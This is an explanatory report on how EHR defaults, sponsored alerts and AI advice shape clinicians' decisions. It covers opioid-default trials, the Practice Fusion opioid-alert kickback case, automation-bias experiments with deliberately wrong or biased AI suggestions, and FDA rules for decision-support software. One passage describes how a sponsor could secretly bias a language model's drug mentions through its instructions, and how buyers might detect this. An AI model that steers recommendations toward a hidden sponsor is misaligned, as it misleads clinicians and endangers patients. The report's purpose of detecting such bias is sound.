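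| A drafted reply to a patient's message | Rewrite the draft, or delete it and start again |

With either list, nothing happens until the doctor picks something, but if the antibiotic is already ticked, the woman gets it unless the doctor unticks it. Some antibiotics for urinary infections strengthen the effect of warfarin, so a preselected drug that suits most patients could make her bleed.

Choosing something other than the default usually takes only a click or two. Hospitals have run experiments on whether that small effort changes what doctors prescribe. These experiments tested fixed screen settings, so they measure the effect of the interface, not of AI.

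### Two ways to favour generic drugs

The University of Pennsylvania's health system tried two designs to get doctors to prescribe cheaper generic drugs, both described in *Generic medication prescription rates after health system-wide redesign of default options* (2016). In the first, internal medicine physicians who searched for a brand name saw only the generic equivalents, and had to click another tab to see the brands. Generic prescribing rose by 5.4 percentage points. The review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports increases of 10.5 points for beta blockers, 4 for statins and 2.1 for proton-pump inhibitors, though the last could be due to chance.

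In November 2014 the health system added a checkbox labelled "dispense as written" to the prescription screen in every specialty. The patient got the generic unless the doctor ticked it. CHIBE's *Changing EHR Default Options Increases Generic Prescribing* (2016), from a behavioural economics centre at the university, reports that the generic share immediately rose from 75% to 98%.

Getting the brand took one extra click in both designs, but the checkbox had about four times the effect of the tab. A likely reason is that doctors who habitually prescribed a brand could click the tab and carry on as before, whereas with the checkbox the same habit produced a generic. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the tab's effect was measured against a control group and the checkbox's was a before-and-after change. But a background trend is unlikely to explain a sudden jump of 23 points.

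### Ten tablets instead of thirty

Preset quantities have had smaller effects in randomised studies. Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, randomised 32 primary care clinics and four emergency department sites in the Bronx. Half kept their usual settings, under which the number of tablets on a new opioid prescription typically started at 30 or blank. In the other half it started at 10. Doctors could type any other number. The table shows the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer:

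| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with the new default | 38.3% | 54.1% | +15.8 points |
| Sites without it | 28.4% | 36.0% | +7.6 points |

After adjustment for differences between sites, doctors and patients, the default accounted for 7.6 points of the rise (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 9.2). Prescribing was already changing everywhere, so without control sites the estimated effect would have been twice as large.

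The effect on the average number of tablets is less certain. The researchers estimate a reduction of 2.1 tablets per prescription, but that depends on their statistical model. The unadjusted average fell more at sites without the default (10.4 tablets) than at sites with it (6.9). A few very large prescriptions can distort an average, so the share of small prescriptions is probably the better measure.

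Overall, patients at the sites with the new default were no more likely to need another prescription or an emergency visit within 30 days. In an exploratory analysis, however, the default had a worse effect on patients taking the most tightly controlled opioids than on those taking others, by 4.8 points for repeat prescriptions and 1.7 points for emergency visits. This suggests ten tablets were too few for some patients in the first group.

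In *Association of Default Electronic Medical Record Settings With Health Care Professional Patterns* (2020), Montoy, Coralic and colleagues also randomised the setting, this time in two California emergency departments. Every four weeks, according to NEJM Journal Watch, each department got a default of 5, 10 or 15 opioid tablets, or no default. MDedge's *Default EMR settings can influence opioid prescribing* reports that doctors prescribed 0.19 more tablets for each extra tablet in the default. At that rate, lowering the default from 15 to 5 would cut the average prescription by about two tablets.

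A default can raise prescription quantities as well as lower them. *Association between electronic medical record implementation of default opioid prescription quantities* describes two emergency departments where doctors had previously typed in the quantity themselves. After a default of 10 tablets was introduced, the share of prescriptions for exactly 10 rose 22.7 points, from 20.6% to 43.3%. The share for 11 to 20 tablets fell by 20.1 points. The remaining 2.6 points came from prescriptions for more than 20 or fewer than 10, so some patients may have received more tablets than their doctor would otherwise have chosen.

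Hospitals can also remove a default, and the two studies of this that Bachhuber and colleagues cite had mixed results. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) found that opioid prescribing fell in one emergency department, but it compared the four months before the change with the four months after, and the Bronx trial shows how misleading that comparison can be.

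Leaving an item off the screen can have a larger effect than presetting it. The review of behavioural interventions describes a study by Munigala and colleagues of an emergency department that cut its menu of urine tests to one option, a urinalysis followed by microscopy if the result calls for it. Urine cultures fell by 46.6% (95% confidence interval 15.6% to 66.2%). That is good if most of the cultures no longer ordered were unnecessary, but a department that copies the change should also count infections diagnosed late.

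### When a strong default is right

Sometimes one choice suits nearly everyone. Most people who start a statin to lower their cholesterol take it for years, so a 90-day supply saves them trips to the pharmacy. *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* reports that the share of 90-day prescriptions rose from 70.7% to 91.7% after that length became the default. The adjusted increase relative to levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, was 20.3 percentage points. The share of patients who switched statin or dose within the 90 days barely changed, so longer prescriptions probably didn't waste many tablets.

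The default also made prescribing more equal. Before the change, Black and Hispanic patients, patients on Medicaid and those in poorer areas were less likely to get a 90-day supply. Afterwards those gaps closed, except that Hispanic patients were still 6.9 points behind white patients, down from 19.9. Busy doctors may not have intended these differences, and asking each of them to choose more carefully would probably have reduced them less.

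The argument for a strong default is weaker when the treatment is dangerous for the patients who shouldn't get it. Suppose a treatment is right for 95 of 100 patients. Without a default, doctors forget it for 20 of the 95 and correctly withhold it from the other five. With the treatment already ticked, they forget it for one of the 95 but wrongly give it to three of the five. Total errors fall from 20 to four. But if giving the treatment wrongly does ten times as much harm as forgetting it, total harm rises from 20 to 31, counting each forgotten treatment as one unit of harm.

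A fixed rule can sometimes remove the problem. The hospital could leave the antibiotic ticked for most patients with a urinary infection but untick it for anyone who takes warfarin, so the doctor has to choose a drug. This works if the software can recognise the exceptions from reliable data, such as a current drug list.

### When AI suggests the order or writes the reply

A committee can review a ten-tablet default once, because every patient gets the same number. An AI model may suggest different orders for each patient. That could help the woman on warfarin, because a model that used her fall, headache and INR could list a head CT first.

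The model could also repeat an earlier mistake. If it uses only the documents behind the first summary of her chart, which pointed to a urinary infection, it may suggest a urine culture and antibiotics. The doctor may then find it reassuring that the orders match the summary, even though both are based on the same incomplete set of documents. A hospital that buys a summary tool and an ordering tool should therefore test them together as well as separately.

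A drafted reply presets more than a number does, because it sets the advice, the tone, the length and which questions go unasked. Suppose the woman's portal message asks what she can take for her headache, and the AI drafts a polite reply recommending paracetamol. The doctor might correct the dose, add a friendly sentence and send it. The right reply would tell her to come in for a scan. Small edits to the draft won't produce that reply, so the doctor has to notice that the draft answers the wrong question.

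The amount of editing is a poor measure of how closely doctors check drafts, because a doctor may rewrite every sentence and keep the bad advice, or read a good draft carefully and send it unchanged. A better test is to give two similar groups of doctors the same patient messages, with drafts for only one group. Assessors who don't know which group wrote each reply then record what it tells the patient to do.

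Time saved is also an incomplete measure. If drafts save a minute on each of the 196 non-urgent messages in the earlier clinic example, doctors gain more than three hours a day. That figure would be the same even if one urgent patient a week received a reassuring reply that no doctor would have written from scratch. The clinic could keep most of the time savings and reduce the risk by not drafting replies to messages flagged as urgent.

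The experiments on tablets and generics don't show how strongly AI suggestions influence doctors. A suggestion tailored to the patient may be more persuasive than a preset number because it looks as if someone has thought about the case, but doctors who distrust AI may be less likely to follow it. The figures of 7.6 and 23 points show only that small changes to a screen can matter and that their effects vary widely.

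### The alert that an opioid maker paid for

Someone also has to decide which actions the software favours, and that person may profit from the choice. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors its electronic health record software for free and earned part of its income from drug companies that paid it to build alerts. In January 2020 it admitted taking a kickback from an opioid maker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, calls the maker "Pharma Co. X". NPR (2020) reported that public documents pointed to Purdue Pharma, which makes OxyContin.

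The maker sold extended-release opioids, which act longer than immediate-release ones. Its leading product was labeled only for severe, round-the-clock pain that other treatments could not control. As public concern about opioids grew, doctors were prescribing lower doses. The two companies had discussed using the record to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but they dropped that idea and developed an alert to increase sales.

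Practice Fusion's pitch targeted patients who had never taken opioids and patients taking only immediate-release opioids. Its staff estimated that the alert would gain the maker 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in revenue. One employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person. In March 2016 the companies signed a $959,700 contract, which the maker's marketing department funded.

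The design had three alerts. The first prompted the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10. The second suggested a longer pain questionnaire for patients who had chronic pain or had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months. The third prompted the doctor to provide a treatment plan when a patient had scored 4 or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and a completed questionnaire. Two unrelated problems, such as a sprained ankle in May and a toothache in July, could therefore trigger the third alert.

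The doctor filled in the plan from a menu. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), which sets out the criminal charges, shows the menu's ten options listed alphabetically, not by rank. Opioid therapy is seventh, with the extended-release kind in brackets, and a doctor could choose physical therapy as easily as an opioid. The bias came from offering extended-release opioids for patients they didn't suit and from repeatedly drawing the doctor's attention to pain.

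A marketing employee at the opioid maker asked for the option, and a Practice Fusion sales employee added it. Neither was a physician. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain, approved it. That March the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had advised doctors to prefer non-opioid treatment for chronic pain, and to start with immediate-release opioids if they prescribed any. Staff at both companies read the guideline while designing the alert but didn't follow it.

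The alerts ran from July 2016 to the spring of 2019 and appeared more than 230 million times. In a December 2016 presentation, Practice Fusion told the maker that prescribing was shifting from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. It also reported that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids had less pain afterwards, the lowest share for any treatment compared, though these patients may have been harder to treat. A lawyer for the maker considered pausing the programme, but it continued for more than two years.

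Practice Fusion admitted that doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. Prosecutors calculated from this difference that the alerts caused tens of thousands of extra prescriptions. The company's admission doesn't include that number, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The company agreed to pay $145 million in total. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*, the civil settlement also covered allegations about thirteen other sponsored alerts, without any finding of liability.

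### How a buyer could detect a sponsor's influence

A record vendor normally earns money by giving doctors software they find useful. When a drug company pays for a prompt, which looks the same to the doctor as an unpaid one, the vendor also gains from changing what doctors prescribe. Patients bear the risk, and they or their insurers pay for the drug.

Reading the contract would not have exposed the problem, because it stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not promote a specific product. The alert didn't name a brand either, but it could still benefit the drugmaker, which claimed 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids and would gain most from any growth in it. Asking users might not have helped, since a dermatologist in the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020) had used the software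 for five years and didn't recall seeing such an alert.

According to the charges, the two companies presented a poster showing that the share of treatment plans that included opioids had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. But the alerts also led doctors to record thousands more plans a month, so the number with opioids could have risen even as the share fell. If doctors went from 3,000 plans a month to 8,000, for example, the number with opioids would rise from 993 to 1,616. The poster also left out how many extended-release opioids doctors had prescribed.

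A buyer could have found the fault by entering a test patient with moderate pain who had never taken an opioid. Once the third alert appeared, the menu would have offered a drug labeled only for severe pain. The buyer could have compared the menu with the label or the federal guideline without seeing the vendor's emails.

The hospital can also ask the vendor to state in writing who paid for each prompt, who proposed or edited its wording and trigger, and which guideline it follows. Vendors may answer dishonestly, so the hospital should also track prescriptions for each drug. If it switches on a new prompt in randomly chosen clinics first, it can compare their prescriptions with those of the other clinics. Practice Fusion's agreement with prosecutors requires an independent organisation to approve any sponsored alert before it goes live, and a hospital could demand the same of its own vendor.

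A sponsor's influence on a language model could be harder to find, because one sentence in the model's instructions might change which drugs it mentions, and there may be no menu to inspect. The buyer can still submit a set of invented cases many times, count how often each drug appears, and repeat the test after every update. If one company's product suddenly appears more often, the buyer would have reason to ask why, although a new guideline could also be the cause.

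### Choosing the options and approving changes

A hospital that controls its own screens must first decide how many options to show. A long list takes time to read, but clinicians choose an option less often when a short list leaves it out, as happened with urine cultures. A reasonable compromise is to show the few choices that suit most patients and make the search box easy to find.

Ranking the list helps only if the hospital can explain the order. As with a queue of patients, the order depends on the measure. A urine culture may come first if tests are ranked by likelihood of a positive result, and a head CT if they are ranked by harm from a missed diagnosis. If two treatments are about equally good, one still has to appear above the other, so the screen should show that the difference is small. Alphabetical order avoids this judgement but puts an option first only because of its name.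 The FDA may also regulate software differently depending on whether it gives a ranked list or a single recommendation.

A list of treatment options should usually include making no change. Practice Fusion's menu had an entry for pain that had resolved but none for continuing the current treatment. A doctor with a stable patient had no option that fit, and could easily have picked a new treatment to complete the form. Choosing "no change" or "wait and reassess" should take no more clicks than choosing a new drug.

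Preselecting an option requires evidence for the specific value chosen, as well as for the principle of using a default. In *Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems*, Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2022) studied a reduction in the default from 30 doses to 12 for young people having their tonsils out. The new default was based on how many doses earlier patients said they had used. Old defaults deserve the same scrutiny. A default of 30 tablets is not neutral just because it came first, and in the Bronx the 44 opioid products had started with different default numbers.

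Clinicians who treat the condition should approve each change together with a pharmacist or laboratory specialist, and nobody who profits from the resulting sales should have a vote. They should review the exact screen that users will see, including any preselected options, because a written description can leave out important details. The hospital should record the old setting, the new setting and the reason for the change, and check that the new setting is still in place after each vendor update. Whoever approves a default prescription of ten tablets should also receive regular counts of patients who came back in pain.

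## How clinicians respond to a flag, a rank or a summary

Researchers often give clinicians deliberately wrong advice and measure how many follow it, because counts of a tool's errors don't show how clinicians will respond to the tool. Following bad advice is only one way software can lead to a mistake, and the others need different experiments.

### Four effects and how to tell them apart

Besides the two errors of automation bias, following a wrong flag and missing what has no flag, clinicians may hold on to the first explanation they saw, which psychologists call anchoring, or stop looking after finding one abnormality. Several of these can happen in the same case. To isolate one, researchers can give two groups of clinicians the same case and change one thing on the screen, as in these invented examples:

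| Effect | Case | One group sees | The other group sees | Researchers count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a wrong flag | Head CT with a harmless calcification | The calcification marked as a bleed | The scan alone | Reports of a bleed |
| Missing what has no flag | Head CT with a thin bleed | The scan with "no bleed detected" | The scan alone | Missed bleeds |
| Anchoring | The confused woman on warfarin | Nine facts, urinary symptoms first | The same nine facts, warfarin and the fall first | Orders for a head CT |
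| Stopping the search | Head CT with a skull fracture and a small bleed | The fracture marked | The scan alone | Missed bleeds |

Both groups in the anchoring experiment need to see the same facts. The two summaries of the woman's chart described earlier would not work, because they differ in their facts as well as their order.

The fracture experiment needs a third group that sees the same scan with the message "no findings". Readers who see the fracture marked may miss the bleed because they stopped looking, or because they assumed the software would have marked a bleed too. If the third group misses the bleed just as often, that assumption is the more likely cause.

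In the Geneva study of head CTs, the residents, who could not see the software's output, found 47 of the 53 bleeds it missed. Seeing the output could have helped them find at most six more bleeds, the ones only the software caught. If false reassurance from unflagged scans had led them to overlook seven of the 47, they would have missed more bleeds overall than they did without the software.

### Wrong categories and biased models

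Dratsch and colleagues tested wrong suggestions in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI system. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the system was simulated. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category:

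| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it, even in the very experienced group, which averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA, the radiology society that published the study. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice would mean extra tests for healthy women.

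These figures compare how radiologists did with correct and wrong suggestions. They don't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion, so a wrong one may do less harm than the table implies. The 30% error rate was also high. A more accurate product would give radiologists fewer chances to go wrong, but they might check it less carefully.

In a study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), 457 clinicians read about patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, according to Physician's Weekly. They assessed two cases without AI for comparison and six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

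Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with the standard model and its explanations, and fell by 11.3 points with the biased model. At those rates, the gain from five cases with the standard model would roughly offset the loss from two with the biased one. The clinicians were answering a survey about written cases, so they could not examine a patient or order a test that might have exposed the error.

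### Newer experiments with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

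The physicians given unchanged recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with unchanged recommendations and 76.1% in the group with flawed ones.

These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the adjusted loss in the other three was about 28 points. The result is more worrying because the physicians were free to ignore the AI. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. The flawed advice was also wrong in half the cases, and no hospital would knowingly buy a tool with that error rate.

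Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of a wrong flag, because the same people read the same scans with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. On the scans where the AI made false marks, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" 63% of the time without AI and 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, while for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%.

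Each group gave only 30 of these ratings per condition, so the experts' apparent immunity may be partly due to chance. It may also reflect the kind of advice. Experts can look at a marked spot and recognise a harmless variation in the artery, but a suggested BI-RADS category doesn't give them anything specific to check.

Wrong AI advice can also change what doctors do even when they have read the image correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which residents assessed breast images alongside AI estimates of risk. Wrong estimates did not make their BI-RADS categories significantly less accurate, but did make their treatment plans significantly worse. In 19.4% of the cases that residents categorised correctly despite a wrong estimate, they changed the treatment plan to match the estimate. A hospital should therefore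 test how the estimates affect what doctors order as well as what they report.

### When clinicians ignore good advice

Clinicians can also trust software too little. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) counted cases of both too much and too little trust in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In their study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, they saw an answer from CORA, a language model that searches medical texts and cites its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

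In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. The physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of these and kept a wrong one in 61. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of these. They rejected correct advice at about the same rate as they accepted wrong advice (36% and 35%).

CORA was right far more often than it was wrong, so the physicians lost more correct answers by rejecting its good advice than by following its bad advice. Their accuracy would have reached 90.9% if they had taken all of its good advice, but only 84.9% if they had instead resisted all of its bad advice. This calculation treats every error as equal, which is reasonable for exam questions but not for patients. A doctor who wrongly stops an anticoagulant may do more harm than several who miss a better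 cream for a rash.

The physicians answered every question twice, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. CORA alone was right about 88% of the time on the 192 questions that three physicians rated, so physicians using it may have done slightly worse than CORA did without them.

In an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 similarly did well alone, but access to it did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). The physicians may have dismissed good answers or asked questions that did not produce them. In a later trial on managing patients, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. *AI Consilium* also cites a review by Wang and colleagues in which clinicians with language models did better on average than clinicians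 alone, though the effect varied widely and many studies had a high risk of bias.

### The order of information and the effect of a priority label

None of these trials gave clinicians the same facts in a different order, so they provide little evidence about anchoring. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, comes closer to testing it. The AI gave its opinion either first or as a second opinion, and physicians did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources. This suggests that seeing the AI's opinion first does not cancel its benefits. To measure anchoring, researchers would need to compare the two arrangements in cases where the AI was wrong.

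Labelling an image high or low priority may also affect how radiologists read it. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* explains that when AI sorts mammograms by risk, cancer is more common on one list than on another, and radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they call an image suspicious. Researchers could test the effect of labels directly by showing the same scans to two groups of radiologists and swapping the labels between the groups.

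It can be sensible for a radiologist to be more suspicious of a faint shadow when the woman is on the high-risk list. Suppose one woman in 20 on that list has cancer, compared with one in 500 on the low-risk list, and the shadow is ten times as likely to appear in a woman with cancer as in one without it. Among women with the shadow, about one in three on the high-risk list would have cancer, compared with about one in 50 on the low-risk list.

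The software endangers a woman with cancer when it puts her on the low-risk list. Her mammogram waits longer, and the radiologist who reads it is less inclined to worry about a shadow. An experiment with randomly assigned labels could measure how much a label changes a radiologist's suspicion. It couldn't show on its own whether the change was harmful, because random labels, unlike real ones, carry no information about the patient's risk.

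### Do explanations help?

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that explanations did not help clinicians in Jabbour's study recover their accuracy when the models were biased. The explanations showed the models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which should have given clinicians a reason to reject the advice.

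Explanations may add little even when the AI is useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone and 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the prediction raised accuracy only to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

An explanation can also make bad advice more convincing. In the CORA study, physicians judged whether each cited source supported the answer. When CORA was right and they were wrong, they switched to its answer in 77% of cases if at least one source seemed to support it, and in 34% if none did. But when CORA was wrong and they were right, they kept their own answer in only eight of the 23 cases where at least one source seemed to support CORA's answer, compared with 23 of the 25 where none did.

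The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomise the citations. A physician who already found CORA's answer plausible may have been quicker to see support for it. Showing the same answer with and without its sources would reveal how much the citations contribute.

A hospital could test whether clinicians use the reasons an AI gives for its suggestions by copying a method from *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. The researchers kept the AI's suggested insulin doses but shuffled the reasons without telling the doctors. If doctors are just as confident with nonsensical reasons as with real ones, the reasons are reassuring them without helping them check the dose.

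### Confidence signals, first opinions, training and required reasons

There is better evidence for signals that warn clinicians when advice is doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of one such signal with 72 physicians who had AI training. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, and the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests, along with a score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Three other language models rated each recommendation, and their average rating determined the light. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

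The trial tested the accuracy figure and the lights together, so it can't show which of them helped. The researchers also planted the errors, and another model may detect a planted error easily. If several models make the same mistake about a drug, the light will be green when the advice is wrong, and the doctor may trust that advice more than they would with no light.

Asking clinicians to form their own opinion first gives them something to compare with the AI's answer. But the physicians in the CORA study did this and still gave up a third of the right answers that CORA contradicted. No group in that study saw CORA's answer first, so the study can't show whether answering alone first protected them. In radiology, a hospital could get some of the benefit with little effort by having the software move a suspected bleed to the front of the worklist but hide its marks until the radiologist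 has recorded a first impression, although the scan's position would still give the radiologist a hint.

Training alone is not enough to stop clinicians from following bad advice. The physicians in the first Pakistani trial had all completed the course and still followed it. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether they would have done worse without the training. A warning may not be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

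A hospital could also require clinicians to write a reason before accepting advice. None of these trials tested this, and it could reduce accuracy. In CORA, good advice corrected 110 answers and bad advice spoiled 17. A form that prevented eight of the bad changes but discouraged 15 of the good ones would have left seven fewer correct answers. The form makes more sense for decisions where a wrong change is especially dangerous, such as stopping an anticoagulant. Requiring a reason only for rejecting advice would encourage clinicians to accept it, because agreeing would take less work.

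### Sixteen clinicians using AICare

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) studied how clinicians examine a tool's output when they can explore the data themselves, which experiments with planted errors don't show. They used AICare, a dashboard in use at hospitals in China that predicts dialysis patients' risk of death within a year and the risk of early birth in women carrying more than one baby. It shows the risk as a curve over past visits, lists the factors behind it, and adds a recommendation from a language model.

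Sixteen clinicians, including nurses and medical students, each assessed ten past cases, five with AICare and five with a plain summary of the same data. With AICare, their perceived workload fell from 47.5 to 41.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, and their confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.7 out of 5. Among the eight clinicians whose accuracy the researchers compared, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Higher confidence without clearly higher accuracy is a mixed result, because a more confident clinician may be less likely to ask a colleague.

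Screen recordings of 12 participants suggest that experience affected how they checked the predictions. The nine senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as the three juniors, and compared past and current data about four times as often. The juniors averaged 75 seconds per case with AICare and 111 without it, while the seniors took slightly longer with it. With AICare, accuracy fell from 73% to 60% among three juniors and rose from 56% to 80% among five seniors.

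This looks like the over-reliance that other experiments found in inexperienced readers, but the evidence is very limited. The juniors' accuracy fell by two cases out of 15. The paper also defines juniors as having five years' experience or less, but its participant list shows only one such person at the hospital that supplied the accuracy figures.

In interviews about AICare, one clinician who usually watched albumin and potassium said its emphasis on sodium and a hormone had broadened her thinking. Another lost trust in it when its recommendation mentioned digestive disease in a patient whose data showed none. Interviews can't show how many errors clinicians missed, because people can only describe the ones they noticed. So although the second account seems to contradict Jabbour's finding that clinicians did not benefit from seeing bad reasons, both may be true.

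### A stroke tool in a Danish hospital

In *Before Deployment* (2026), Nielsen, Børsen and Knudsen followed a Danish hospital from 2019 to 2024 as it prepared to use Apollo, software that flags urgent findings on brain MRI. They observed about 60 hours of meetings, clinical work and pilot sessions and interviewed six people. Nielsen also worked as a project manager at Cerebriu, the company involved, which gave her unusual access but also a stake in the project. The study covers planning and pilots, so it can't show how staff would behave after months of routine use.

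In a January 2022 pilot, a neuroradiologist found the red marks on urgent scans stressful. Apollo also sometimes kept flagging scans after the radiologist had reviewed them, so its list risked becoming another queue to watch. The neuroradiologist thought the colours would help on busy shifts but not when only one or two brain scans were waiting, which fits the waiting-time calculations for quiet and busy lists.

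Staff already had ways of deciding what was urgent. Radiographers weighed calls from neurologists against trauma cases, scanner time and whether anyone was free to move the patient. When a booking error pushed a patient with a suspected stroke down the queue, a neurologist phoned to have the patient moved back up. An AI flag would be one more thing for radiographers to weigh, and they might have good reasons not to act on it first.

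Timing also affected whether staff could use the output. On the first day, the team sent 11 cases to Apollo and received no results within an hour, because the images most important for detecting a stroke had not transferred properly. In other early tests, processing sometimes took ten minutes, by which time staff might already have made a decision. If the screen doesn't distinguish scans the software has cleared from those it hasn't analysed, a radiologist may take the lack of a flag as reassurance when there is no result.

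Radiologists asked why Apollo had flagged a scan and learned that it did not yet show its reasons. One replied that they would still have to go through the scan themselves. That is a sensible response to an unexplained flag, but if radiologists do this for every scan, the software can save time only by changing the order in which scans are read.

Staff also worried about blame. At a planning workshop in 2023, a radiographer asked who would be responsible if a neurologist acted on a wrong flag. A senior neurologist answered that the decision stays with the doctor. Others feared that ignoring a flag could later be held against them. A doctor with that fear may follow a flag despite doubts, or order an extra scan to be safe. Before switching on such a tool, a hospital should therefore decide whether staff may ignore a flag or must respond to it, and who must respond at night.

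## Which of these functions regulators review

In the United States, the FDA reviews AI triage devices before vendors can sell them. Software that ranks treatments doesn't need FDA review if it meets four criteria, and the vendor makes the first judgement about whether it does. A hospital deciding how staff should respond to a flag may therefore be wrong to assume that a regulator has already checked the software.

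### The four US criteria

Congress set the criteria in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. Software that meets all four is not a medical device in US law. The FDA explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and not binding. A consultancy's transcript, Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), dates the current text to 29 January 2026. To be exempt, the software must:

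1. not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body;
2. display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines;
3. support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
4. let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

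The first two criteria concern the input. A potassium of 4.0 in the record is medical information, but the electrical response from which the analyser calculates it is a signal. A blood pressure from a routine check is information, while a continuous stream of readings is a pattern. The FDA draws no exact line between the two, but it treats hourly oxygen and heart rate readings as a pattern.

Under the third criterion, the software may offer options but not a specific directive. For the fourth, the FDA recommends that vendors name the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software. The screen should also show what is unknown about the patient, including missing data.

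### Five products

| Product | Status under the FDA guidance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI triage device for head CT | Device | It analyses an image |
| Sepsis alarm | Device | It gives a specific, time-critical warning |
| Prioritised list of treatments | Can be exempt | Clinicians must be able to review the basis |
| Discharge summary | Can be exempt | The same condition applies |
| Draft summary of a radiologist's findings, with one recommendation | Enforcement discretion | It makes a single recommendation but does not analyse the image |

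The FDA considers a sepsis alarm a device even if it uses only information from the patient's record. An alert like the one in the SCREEN trial would therefore be a device if a company sold it in the US, even though it only adds up three points. Showing the score on a dashboard instead of in a pop-up might not change this. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules for software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack or stroke from a few standard measurements, but it does intend to enforce them for software that predicts a heart attack or stroke within 24 hours. A sepsis score also predicts an event hours away, so it is probably a device too.

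Two of the FDA's examples of software that ranks treatments are almost the same, but the one for chemotherapy drugs can be exempt from device regulation, while the one for depression treatments is a device. Both match the patient's diagnosis and demographics against published studies, and neither is for urgent decisions. The chemotherapy software gives the doctor the full study reports, the basis for the ranking, the studies that best match the patient, and the drugs' warnings. The depression software leaves these out. A buyer therefore has to check what the software shows the doctor to judge a vendor's claim that its list is exempt.

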